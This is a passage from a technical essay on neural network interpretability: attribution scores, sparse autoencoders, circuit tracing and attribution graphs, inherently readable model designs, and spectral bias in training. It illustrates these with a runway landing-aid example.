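Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the rule correctly recognises each of the two behaviours. No rule can guarantee a better combination of the two than a coin flip. The proof keeps the function fixed inside the window and changes it outside to give the score any desired value. A network whose output rises inside the window can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls there.

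This means that we can't infer the direction of an effect, or its absence, from such a score without knowing more about the network. The scores may still be informative for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests used single pixels, which seldom matter much alone, so they are weaker evidence about patches of pixels.

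Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input and running the network again. If a network's Lipschitz constant is 1, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output. The check detects more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by over 1%, and it raises no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and ordinary networks usually have much larger Lipschitz constants. Still, an engineer who suspects that a network relies on the car park beside the runway can edit it out of a few hundred photographs and learn more than from a heat map.

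### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function. Integrated gradients meets this requirement, so it cannot show which internal steps a network uses. Researchers have to look at the activations to find those steps, but superposition mixes several features in each neuron.

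Dictionary learning tries to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that copies a layer's activations x through a much wider layer, most of whose units are off:

a = ReLU(W₁x), x̂ = W₂a, trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Each column of W₂ is one dictionary item, and aᵢ is the amount of item i used. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second adds λ for each unit of an item used. Newer versions omit the second term and keep only the k largest amounts.

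The aerial photograph example from the previous section shows why the penalty is needed. Two neurons stored stripes as (−1, 0), a car park as (0.5, 0.87) and a lake as (0.5, −0.87). A photograph with stripes and a car park gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). One unit each of stripes and car park reproduces these activations exactly, but so do two units of each plus one of lake, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. At λ per unit, the penalty is 2λ for the first combination, which is correct, and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first.

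However, a dictionary with a fourth item pointing along (−0.5, 0.87) would reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of only λ. Someone would label that item "stripes beside a car park", although the network has no such feature. The objective favors reconstructions that use few items, and researchers hope that these will also be meaningful.

Researchers label an item by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it makes more likely, but this can mislead them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, a task small enough to check every item on all 10,000 sums. From text examples alone, they had thought one item meant "the sum ends in 5". Testing it on every sum showed that it responded only when the two numbers ended in 6 and 9.

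The dictionary also determines the level of detail for its users. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item for "scientist" that may split into separate items for Einstein and Turing as the dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found that no item was active on all twelve.

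The items also don't add up to the whole activation. Ameisen and colleagues measured a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model with ten million items, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku with thirty million. The leftover is a list of numbers without labels. Training minimises the average error, and an item for something rare reduces that average very little, even though rare cases may be the ones that matter to a safety engineer. If one photograph in 10,000 contains a lake and ignoring the lake adds 1 to the squared error for that photograph, the average rises by only 0.0001.

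### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is the set of features and connections through which a network produces some behaviour. Researchers have mostly studied circuits in language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The layers of these models alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and blocks of neurons that process each position separately.

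In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed replacing those blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is trained like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts a block's output from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which each item takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. A network with these transcoders in place of its neurons is called a replacement model.

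The replacement model makes mistakes, so for each prompt they add back the difference between its activations and the original's as "error nodes". They also freeze attention at the values it had in the original. The corrected model now gives exactly the same output on that prompt, and its items affect each other linearly. The strength of a connection is simply

strength = activation of the earlier item × weight to the later item

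and each item's input is the sum of its incoming strengths. The resulting attribution graph may have millions of connections. A program removes those with little influence on the answer, and a person groups similar items by hand. For one prompt, a pruned graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness. This score is different from the completeness of an attribution. It measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from items and tokens, as opposed to error nodes. A graph with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

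For the prompt "36+59=", the graph has one path for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the sum, which join to give 95. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" items inside the original model. The model then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" items should have given 92, but it gave 91. The last-digit path appears to be separate from the others, but the explanation of how the model gets the last digit is only roughly right.

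Across many pairs of items, the graph's predicted influence of the earlier item on the later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier item. When the researchers disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The case studies were also a fairly lenient test, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of items and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

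Freezing attention creates a bigger gap. When the model is asked which year the Second World War ended, it picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that B was marked as the correct answer but not how the model identified it, because that step ran through attention. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless". In another case, the model was given a disguised request for malicious software, and nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

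### How much the replacements cover

In 2025, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model, running without error nodes, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were deliberately difficult, limited to those on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but on the study's own prompts, so the two figures are hard to compare. In *DifFRACT* (2026), the image generator FLUX.1 still produced qualitatively the same pictures on 512 prompts after researchers replaced all 32 of its blocks of neurons.

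Attribution graphs also have a stricter measure, the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the answer that starts at the prompt rather than at error nodes. If each node gets 80% of its input from items and tokens, the completeness score is 0.80, but over a path of two steps the replacement score falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The graph for a representative prompt in the 2025 work scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37, partly because the paths were longer.

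*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports some of the best results so far, for the open language model Qwen3-8B-Base. The transcoder could place a fixed total of 360 active items in whichever layers they helped most, instead of using ten in every layer. Completeness reached 0.902 and the replacement score 0.617. The transcoder still left 27% of the variation in the blocks' outputs unexplained on average, and roughly 40% in the hardest middle layers. Completeness was higher than in 2025, but the difference isn't a precise measure of progress because the models differ. A replacement score near 0.6 means that a large part of the influence on the answer still begins in unlabelled leftovers.

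The circuits people interpret are usually smaller than the graphs these scores describe. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses one study whose full graphs scored well, but whose interpreted circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that 21% of the behaviour remained when everything outside the circuit was set to its average value. Removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

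Attribution methods still perform poorly when they are applied to dictionary items. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares scores for 116 dictionary items with the effect of artificially strengthening each one. Scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.26 to 0.28, but did not correlate significantly with its direction. The weights of a linear classifier predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

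### Several explanations for one behaviour

More than one circuit may reproduce a behaviour perfectly. Suppose two neurons, a and b, each output 1 when the image contains stripes and 0 otherwise, and the network computes min(1, a + b). Deleting either neuron alone changes nothing, so the circuit with only a and the circuit with only b are both perfect explanations. An engineer who found the first circuit and monitored a would miss a fault that made b output 1 over a car park.

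Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate. They trained the networks on simple logical functions and found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one matched the network's internal states. Larger networks have more candidate explanations, too many to list.

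Cross-layer transcoders add another ambiguity, because one step in the graph may stand for several steps in the network. Suppose a network detects stripes in one layer, infers a runway from them in the next and uses the runway in a third. A transcoder feature that reads the stripes can write "runway" directly into the later layers, which requires one fewer active feature but removes the intermediate step from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible example, in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers but the graph shows them collapsed into one.

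Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random starting weights and found that dictionaries of about 131,000 items for one block of the language model Llama 3 8B shared about 30% of their items. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate items and items that never activate. An unstable item can still describe something real, since two dictionaries may divide the same network activity in different ways. But a safety argument that relies on a particular item needs some reason to think that the item reflects the network and isn't an accident of one dictionary's training run.

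### Practical tests and the defence

If dictionaries isolate the concepts a network represents, they should help detect those concepts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, some on dictionary items and others directly on the raw activations. The direct classifiers worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts absent from their training data. Classifiers limited to a moderate number of dictionary items performed adequately on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

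Defenders reply that this was the wrong job for a dictionary. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that an engineer who already has examples of a concept should train a classifier on them, and that dictionaries are useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. This seems right to me. A dictionary might reveal that a landing network responds to car parks, and the engineer could then test that on edited photographs. But if the dictionary has no item for car parks, it would be much less safe to conclude that the network ignores them.

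Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Such an explanation is enough for many repairs, but not for the monitor in the example above, which depended on knowing about both neurons. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as a source of hypotheses, which they then check by intervening in the original model. They expect better replacement models to explain more behaviour, though they say a very different way of dividing up the network might overtake theirs.

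### From tested inputs to all inputs

The arithmetic behind an attribution is exact, but an engineer who infers from it that the network "uses" the runway markings has only a hypothesis. A label on a dictionary item is also a hypothesis, as is an untested attribution graph. Such hypotheses are useful when searching for faults, because a wrong guess wastes only an afternoon.

An intervention in the original network supports a causal claim about the tested inputs. Statistics can extend that claim slightly. If a circuit correctly predicts the effect of an intervention on 300 randomly drawn approaches, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of approaches drawn the same way. This is the calculation from the first section with photographs in place of flight hours, and it falls just as far short of establishing a failure rate of one in a billion. Testing more circuits does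 not help with conditions missing from the sample, such as a snow-covered runway.

An explanation can be claimed to hold for all inputs only if there is a limit on how much the parts it omits can change the network's output. For the ten-fold tent, a short proof shows that nothing was omitted. For a real network, a reconstruction error of 27% is an average over samples, and the worst-case error may be far larger. Greenspan and colleagues propose obtaining guaranteed limits by adapting methods from statistical physics, where theories of large-scale behaviour also explain why fine detail can be ignored. This is still a research agenda, and the attribution graphs of 2026 have no such guarantee.

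## Can a network be built to be readable from the start?

The methods in the previous section start from a trained network, and each leaves part of it unexplained. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, engineers should instead use an inherently interpretable model, one whose form is restricted so that people can follow its calculation directly.

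### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched an opaque model on every input, it would itself be a readable model with the same behaviour, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person relying on it usually can't tell which ones. An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. For example, a program that predicts rearrest may use age and criminal record but not race. Because age and criminal record correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, an "explanation" based on race could still reproduce many of the predictions.

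Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables whose columns already mean something. COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts, takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if–then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Short rules are also easier to use correctly because they need fewer entries. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three.

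Rudin also suggests why accurate readable models might be common. When data are finite and noisy, many different models are often almost equally accurate, and a large and varied set of such models probably includes a simple one. If so, choosing an opaque model sacrifices readability without a meaningful gain in accuracy. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally good interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

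One reply is that readable models take more work. Finding the best short rule list means minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule is included only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in general, although a specialised program finished it for the Broward County data in under a minute. Rudin argues that in a high-stakes setting the extra effort is worth making to avoid a flawed model, which is surely right for an aircraft.

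Other objections to Rudin's argument are stronger. COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin says, it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The argument from many equally good models is also weaker when the input largely determines the answer. People with the same age and record go on to behave differently, so many models predict their behavior about equally well. But a photograph of a runway largely fixes where the corners are, and a landing aid must find them to within about two pixels, so a simple model is much less likely to match the best ones. Finally, even Rudin grants that a post hoc explanation would have revealed one network's reliance on the word "portable" printed on X-rays.

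### One curve for each input

An additive model computes

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where β is a constant and each f is a learned curve. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, made each curve a small neural network that receives a single input. An engineer can plot every curve, and the plots are the whole model.

Additive models are limited because no input can change the effect of another. For example, an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline equals its distance from the threshold times the tangent of its angle off the centreline. At 3 degrees, this is about 314 metres from 6,000 metres away and 15 metres from 280 metres away. At 0 degrees, it is zero at both distances. An additive model must add the same amount for the change from 0 to 3 degrees at either distance, so it will be wrong by about 75 metres or more in at least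 one of these four cases.

Adding terms for pairs of inputs, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), solves this problem. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that adding pairs to a standard additive model reduced its typical error in predicting bicycle rentals from 99.8 to 49.4. But Koike considers the resulting surfaces too irregular for people to interpret. His alternative allows only a smooth hill or valley for each pair, and with 15 of them its error was 66.0. A smaller version with three predicts who survived the *Titanic*. For one passenger, the log-odds are −0.010 + 0.005 − 2.012 + 0.097 = −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of the total comes from the −2.012 term, which lowers the predicted odds for older passengers in third class.

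Even a plotted curve can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose two altimeters, x₁ and x₂, always agree in the training data. The models x₁, x₂ and 10x₁ − 9x₂ then fit equally well, but if the first altimeter reads 5 metres high in flight, the last model is wrong by 50 metres. An engineer can see the 10 and the −9 and reject that model, but readability is less help in finding out what drives the outcome. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) replaced a true cause in artificial data with a correlated variable, and the error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539. They urge restraint in calling additive models suitable for safety-critical use.

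### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck splits the network into two functions, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) writes as

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first function, usually a large network, turns a photograph x into scores ĉ for named concepts such as "yellow throat". The second, often a short weighted sum, turns the scores into an answer ŷ, such as a species of bird. A user who sees a wrong concept score can correct it and run the second function again. The landing aid in the first section is built similarly. Its network finds four named points, and the system then uses ordinary geometry to compute its answer from them.

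A concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't describe. For example, "threshold stripes" might score 0.90 when there is a lake beside the runway and 0.91 when there isn't. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second function can learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male".

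Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards each internal value for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, one value could encode the entire image. They propose predicting each internal value from the true concept alone and penalising the squared difference, which pulls the internal values for all photographs with stripes towards the same value.

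One measure of leakage takes the share of uncertainty about the answer that a concept score removes and subtracts the share that the true concept would remove. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for a probabilistic version, from one training run each. An energy-based design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not prove that the concepts explain the answer.

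Forcing every concept to be exactly 0 or 1 reduces leakage, but *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that models built this way often lose accuracy and are difficult to train. Ten yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, and if the answer depends on something outside the list, the model must either leak that information or do without it. *CBM-Bench* also found that concept scores were often based on the wrong part of the image, even in models with high accuracy.

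The landing aid is safer from leakage because its geometry is a fixed formula that cannot learn to decode hidden signals. But only this second half of the system is readable, and the network that finds the corners is as opaque as before.

### Comparing with stored cases

A prototype network keeps parts of training images, such as the head of a blue jay, and compares a new image with them:

class score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

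Each s is the similarity between a stored part and the best-matching part of the new image, and each w is a learned weight, so a user can see how much each stored part contributed to the result. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are built from.

The user can't see why the network counts two parts as similar. Satkiewicz (2024) points out in *Towards White Box Deep Learning* that an ordinary network turns the images into activations before comparing them. Two patches may look alike to a person because both show a throat, while the network may be comparing their background colour.

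The same limit applies to comparisons between rows of a table. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents KernelICL, which predicts with a weighted average of the answers in the training data. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the second stayed healthy, the predicted risk is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The average is transparent, but a large network still produces the internal descriptions that determine the weights.

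Partition-of-unity networks make a different last step readable. In the version by Aldroubi (2026), in *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions*, each class except the last has a gate q between 0 and 1, and the probability of class i is

hᵢ = qᵢ × (1 − q₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

The last class receives whatever probability remains, so the total is always 1. For one unclear image of a 7, the gates for 2, 3 and 7 were 0.31, 0.37 and 1.00, and the other gates before 7 were closed. The probabilities were therefore 0.31 for a 2, 0.69 × 0.37 = 0.26 for a 3, and 0.69 × 0.63 = 0.43 for a 7. The gate values show exactly where the uncertainty arises, but they don't explain why the gate for 3 was partly open, because that gate is itself an ordinary network with two hidden layers.

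### Composing readable parts

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks try to make the whole calculation visible. An ordinary network has a weight on each connection and a fixed function at each neuron. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has a learned curve on each connection, and its nodes only add:

node j = φ₁ⱼ(x₁) + φ₂ⱼ(x₂) + …

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from sums and functions of one variable. In practice, the network's one-variable functions are often splines, which are smooth pieces joined end to end, and their form affects how easily the network learns rapid variation.

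With one layer, this is an additive model. A second layer lets it multiply, so it can represent the sideways distance that the additive model could not. If u is the distance and v is the tangent of the angle, the first layer computes a = u + v and b = u − v, and the second computes a²/4 − b²/4, which equals uv. The network needs only six curves, all of them familiar. Yet a, the sum of a distance and a tangent, has no physical meaning, and a reader has to recognize the algebraic identity to see that the network multiplies u by v.

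More layers make this worse. The ten-fold tent from the second section is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network with one easily read curve on each of ten connections, yet its uneven version may have no short description. Wider layers also add to the problem, since two adjacent layers of 384 nodes, the width of the landing network, would have 147,456 curves between them.

*Compositional Function Networks* (Li, 2026) builds models from named functions such as sine waves, polynomials and bell curves. A model with a single sine function, fitted to noisy measurements of an oscillation, recovered an amplitude of 1.9988 and a frequency of 1.4999, where the true values were 2 and 1.5. The fitted model is as readable as a textbook formula, but Li chose the sine function in advance.

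For photographs, Li uses many layers of convolutions, which are grids of learned weights that slide across the image. The best version got 96.24% right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 96.00% for a strong ordinary network. It also borrows several components from ordinary networks, and Li concedes that these obscure the meaning of individual nodes. Naming a convolution does not make its weights easier to interpret, so the result is poor evidence that readable image networks now match ordinary ones in accuracy.

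### Where readable designs compete

The case is strongest for tables. SparXnet, from Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, is an additive network that learns which few inputs to use:

score = β + θ₁f₁(selected input) + … + θ_K f_K(selected input)

Each selection starts as a weighted mixture of all the inputs, and training pushes nearly all the weight onto one. The figures below give the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability, and XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

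| Data | Ordinary network | SparXnet | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult income | 0.887 | 0.899 | 0.854 | 0.924 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Credit risk | 0.893 | 0.910 | 0.851 | 0.949 |
| Customer churn | 0.754 | 0.832 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| Heart disease | 0.874 | 0.853 | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Recidivism | 0.668 | 0.703 | 0.716 | 0.715 |

SparXnet beat the ordinary network on five of the six datasets, though only barely on breast cancer, and lost to XGBoost on all six. Logistic regression, the simplest model here, beat the ordinary network on four. This supports Rudin's view of tabular data, but it also suggests that the ordinary network was a weak baseline.

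Tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables, are harder for readable networks to match. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.872 for one of them, TabPFN v2, and 0.848 for a smaller model trained to output Shapley attributions with its predictions. Miftachov and colleagues report that KernelICL matches existing foundation models on 55 datasets, but only its last step is made readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network that uses a sparse autoencoder to assign meanings to its internal features. The network matched XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly behind on another.

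For control systems with few inputs, the evidence is promising but indirect. On artificial data with one class inside a ring of the other, Aldroubi replaced the neural gate with a circular shell described by four numbers. It scored 98.9%, compared with 98.6% for an ordinary network with 1,218 weights. Such shapes suit problems with few dimensions, and Aldroubi warns that the amount of numbers needed to describe them may grow rapidly as dimensions are added. A collision-avoidance system with few inputs seems a natural candidate, but neither Aldroubi nor Li tested a controller.

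On images, readable designs come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks mainly when they keep an opaque network inside. Aldroubi's gated network reached 70.65% accuracy on photographs in 100 classes, compared with 71.76% for an ordinary network of similar size. Satkiewicz went further and designed all four layers of an image network to be readable. The layers classify pixels as on, off or undecided, detect bright lines, match eight adjustable shapes, and combine the matches with a logical rule. The network has about 5,000 weights, and its main task is to tell a handwritten 3 from a 5. Each layer depends on knowledge of how digits look, and nobody has comparable rules for recognizing every runway in all lighting conditions.

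Language is even harder, because a list of named concepts would have to cover anything a text might be about. Ledent and Liu note that even knowing which words mattered most to a prediction does not explain how a model used grammar or recognised irony. They did not test their designs on text, and neither did Li or Aldroubi.

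## Why do networks learn smooth patterns first, and can that be corrected?

Training fits smooth patterns first and sharp ones late or never, a tendency called spectral bias. This affects even networks designed to be readable. Engineers can partly correct it, but doing so tends to make the network more sensitive to small changes in its input.

### Two kinds of frequency

A sum of sine waves can represent almost any function used in engineering. The wave sin(2πkx) has frequency k, meaning it completes k cycles as x goes from 0 to 1. A gentle hill consists mostly of low frequencies, while a sudden jump also contains high ones.

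*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of "frequency" for a network that processes images. Image frequency is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so painted threshold stripes have a high image frequency. Response frequency is how fast the network's output changes when a pixel's brightness changes. Spectral bias concerns response frequency, which may need to be low even for a photograph full of fine stripes, or high even for a blurred one.

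### What the first experiments found

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network learned the lowest frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as strong as the lowest. When they shifted the weights of trained networks in random directions, the high frequencies deteriorated most, so high frequencies seem to depend on weights finely tuned to one another.

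Measuring every frequency is impractical for handwritten digits, because each image has 784 inputs. Rahaman and colleagues instead added wave-shaped noise to the correct answers. Low-frequency noise harmed the network's performance on clean validation data, but high-frequency noise barely affected its best performance, because the network learned the true answers before the noise. In one run, the network matched the true answers at about the 200th training step and spent the rest of training fitting the noise.

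Xu and colleagues split each image's label into a smooth, low-frequency part and a high-frequency remainder. The smooth part was a weighted average of the labels of similar images, and they subtracted it from the original label to get the remainder. The smooth part converged faster in a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and VGG16, a larger standard image classifier.

Some iterative methods work in the opposite order. When Xu and colleagues solved an equation from physics with the Jacobi method, a much older numerical technique, the high frequencies converged first. They then used a network to find the smooth part of the solution and switched to the Jacobi method for the rest. This was faster than using either alone, provided they switched at the right moment.

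Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias in modern classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, as they report in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. Researchers have studied classifiers less than networks that fit curves. In *Understanding the Spectral Bias of Coordinate Based MLPs Via Training Dynamics*, Lazzari and Liu (2023) called spectral bias in classification "largely unexplored" and declined to make strong claims about it.

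### Why nearby inputs are hard to tell apart

The clearest explanation applies to very wide networks trained in small steps. Their weights hardly change during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. Its training depends on a table of numbers called the neural tangent kernel, which has an entry for each pair of training inputs. The entry is a sum over all weights, where each term multiplies the slope of the output with respect to that weight at one input by the same slope at the other. If the entry is large, a training step that raises the output at one input also raises it at the other.

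Suppose a collision-avoidance network has only two training inputs, which are nearly identical encounters. Each has an entry of 0.5005 with itself and 0.4995 with the other. If r₁ and r₂ are the errors, and η is the training rate, then

- rate of change of r₁ = −η(0.5005r₁ + 0.4995r₂)
- rate of change of r₂ = −η(0.4995r₁ + 0.5005r₂)

Adding the two lines shows that r₁ + r₂ shrinks at a rate of 1 × η. Subtracting them shows that r₁ − r₂ shrinks at a rate of only 0.001 × η. The numbers 1 and 0.001 are the eigenvalues of the kernel, and the sum and the difference correspond to its eigenvectors, the patterns of error that shrink independently of one another. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) give the general rule in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*:

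error along an eigenvector after time t ≈ initial error × exp(−η × eigenvalue × t)

With η = 1, reducing the error a hundredfold takes ln 100 / 1 ≈ 4.6 time units for the sum and ln 100 / 0.001 ≈ 4,605 for the difference. If both encounters call for "turn left", with a target of 1, the network learns this in 4.6 units. If one calls for "turn left" and the other for "turn right", with targets of 1 and −1, the whole error lies in the difference. After 4.6 units, a network that starts with outputs of 0 has covered about 0.5% of the distance to its targets.

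With many inputs spaced evenly around a circle, the kernel's eigenvectors are sine waves. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, calculated the eigenvalues for kernels of 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers. In each case, the eigenvalues fell roughly as 1/k², where k is the frequency. By this rule, a wave of frequency 50 takes 100 times as long to learn as one of frequency 5. Adding layers raises all the eigenvalues but does not change the exponent, so high frequencies still take longer to learn than low ones by about the same factor.

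The order of learning also depends on the data. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) describes the bias as one toward the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns along which the inputs vary most. These are usually low frequencies, but the paper includes inputs constructed so that a network learns frequencies near a chosen value before lower ones.

Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, study simpler models that add up fixed functions with trainable coefficients. They prove that under certain conditions one frequency takes longer to learn than another, and that the slower one is usually, but not always, the higher one. They also distinguish two reasons why a wave may be missing from a trained model: the model can represent only a small share of the wave's energy (low capacity), or it is slow to learn the part it can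 represent. If the capacity is 0.1, 90% of the wave's energy stays missing however long training lasts. The distinction is useful to an engineer whose network has missed a detail, because more training only helps with slow learning.

### Is training or architecture responsible?

In the kernel explanation, gradient descent produces the bias. Rahaman and colleagues also explained the bias through training. A function that varies rapidly has steep slopes, which need large weights, and weights grow only gradually during training. They tracked how much each layer could stretch its input and found that this rose as the network fitted higher frequencies.

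In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave untrained networks random weights, ran them on a grid of inputs and measured the frequencies in the resulting functions. ReLU networks produced smooth functions almost every time, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks that used sine, Gaussian or tanh instead of ReLU produced much more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made functions simpler, while multiplying activations by one another made them more complex.

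Teney and colleagues tested whether an architecture that favours simple functions still does so when training starts from a complex one. They chose initial weights that gave a complex function, and gradient descent still did not end in a complex solution. They conclude that the architecture shapes both the untrained network and the solutions that training finds, but they do not rule out a separate contribution from gradient descent. The two explanations overlap, because the kernel is calculated from slopes that the architecture determines.

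Researchers also disagree about ReLU. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) argues that its kink weakens the bias toward smooth patterns, but Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks were the most reliably simple. Both may be right, because a single kink contains high frequencies that a smooth curve lacks, while a random sum of many kinks is usually smooth overall.

### How far the kernel explanation holds

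The kernel explanation leaves out that real networks have finite width and that their weights move. Ganguli and Constantinescu tested the effect of this omission using the repeated tent function from the second section. They proved that fitting L copies of the tent with the kernel takes on the order of 4ᴸ examples, because each copy doubles the frequency and the number of examples needed grows with the square of the frequency.

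They compared this with the minimax requirement, the number of examples the best possible method would need to learn the hardest function that a network of the same size can represent. This number is between about L³ and L⁴ for the tent networks. With ten copies, and ignoring constant factors, the kernel needs about a million examples, while the best possible method needs at most 10,000. The gap disappears on smooth targets. When the target was a low-frequency cosine, the kernel was about as accurate as an ordinary network when both had few examples, and more accurate when both had many.

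Ordinary training did not reach the minimax requirement on the tent function either. With more than about five copies, every network that Ganguli and Constantinescu trained ended with a squared error of about 1/12, the same as a network that outputs 1/2 for every input. Wider and deeper networks, smooth activation functions and several training methods did not help.

An ordinary two-layer network learned another rapidly varying function, the product of the first four numbers in a list of thirty, each either 1 or −1. Reversing the sign of any of these four reverses the answer. From 10,000 examples, the network reached an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, while the kernel did no better than a constant guess. The network can succeed because training changes its weights so that it relies on the inputs that matter. The kernel explanation therefore overstates how hard some functions are for a real network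 to learn, and it is an open question which ones.

### Does the bias make networks less safe?

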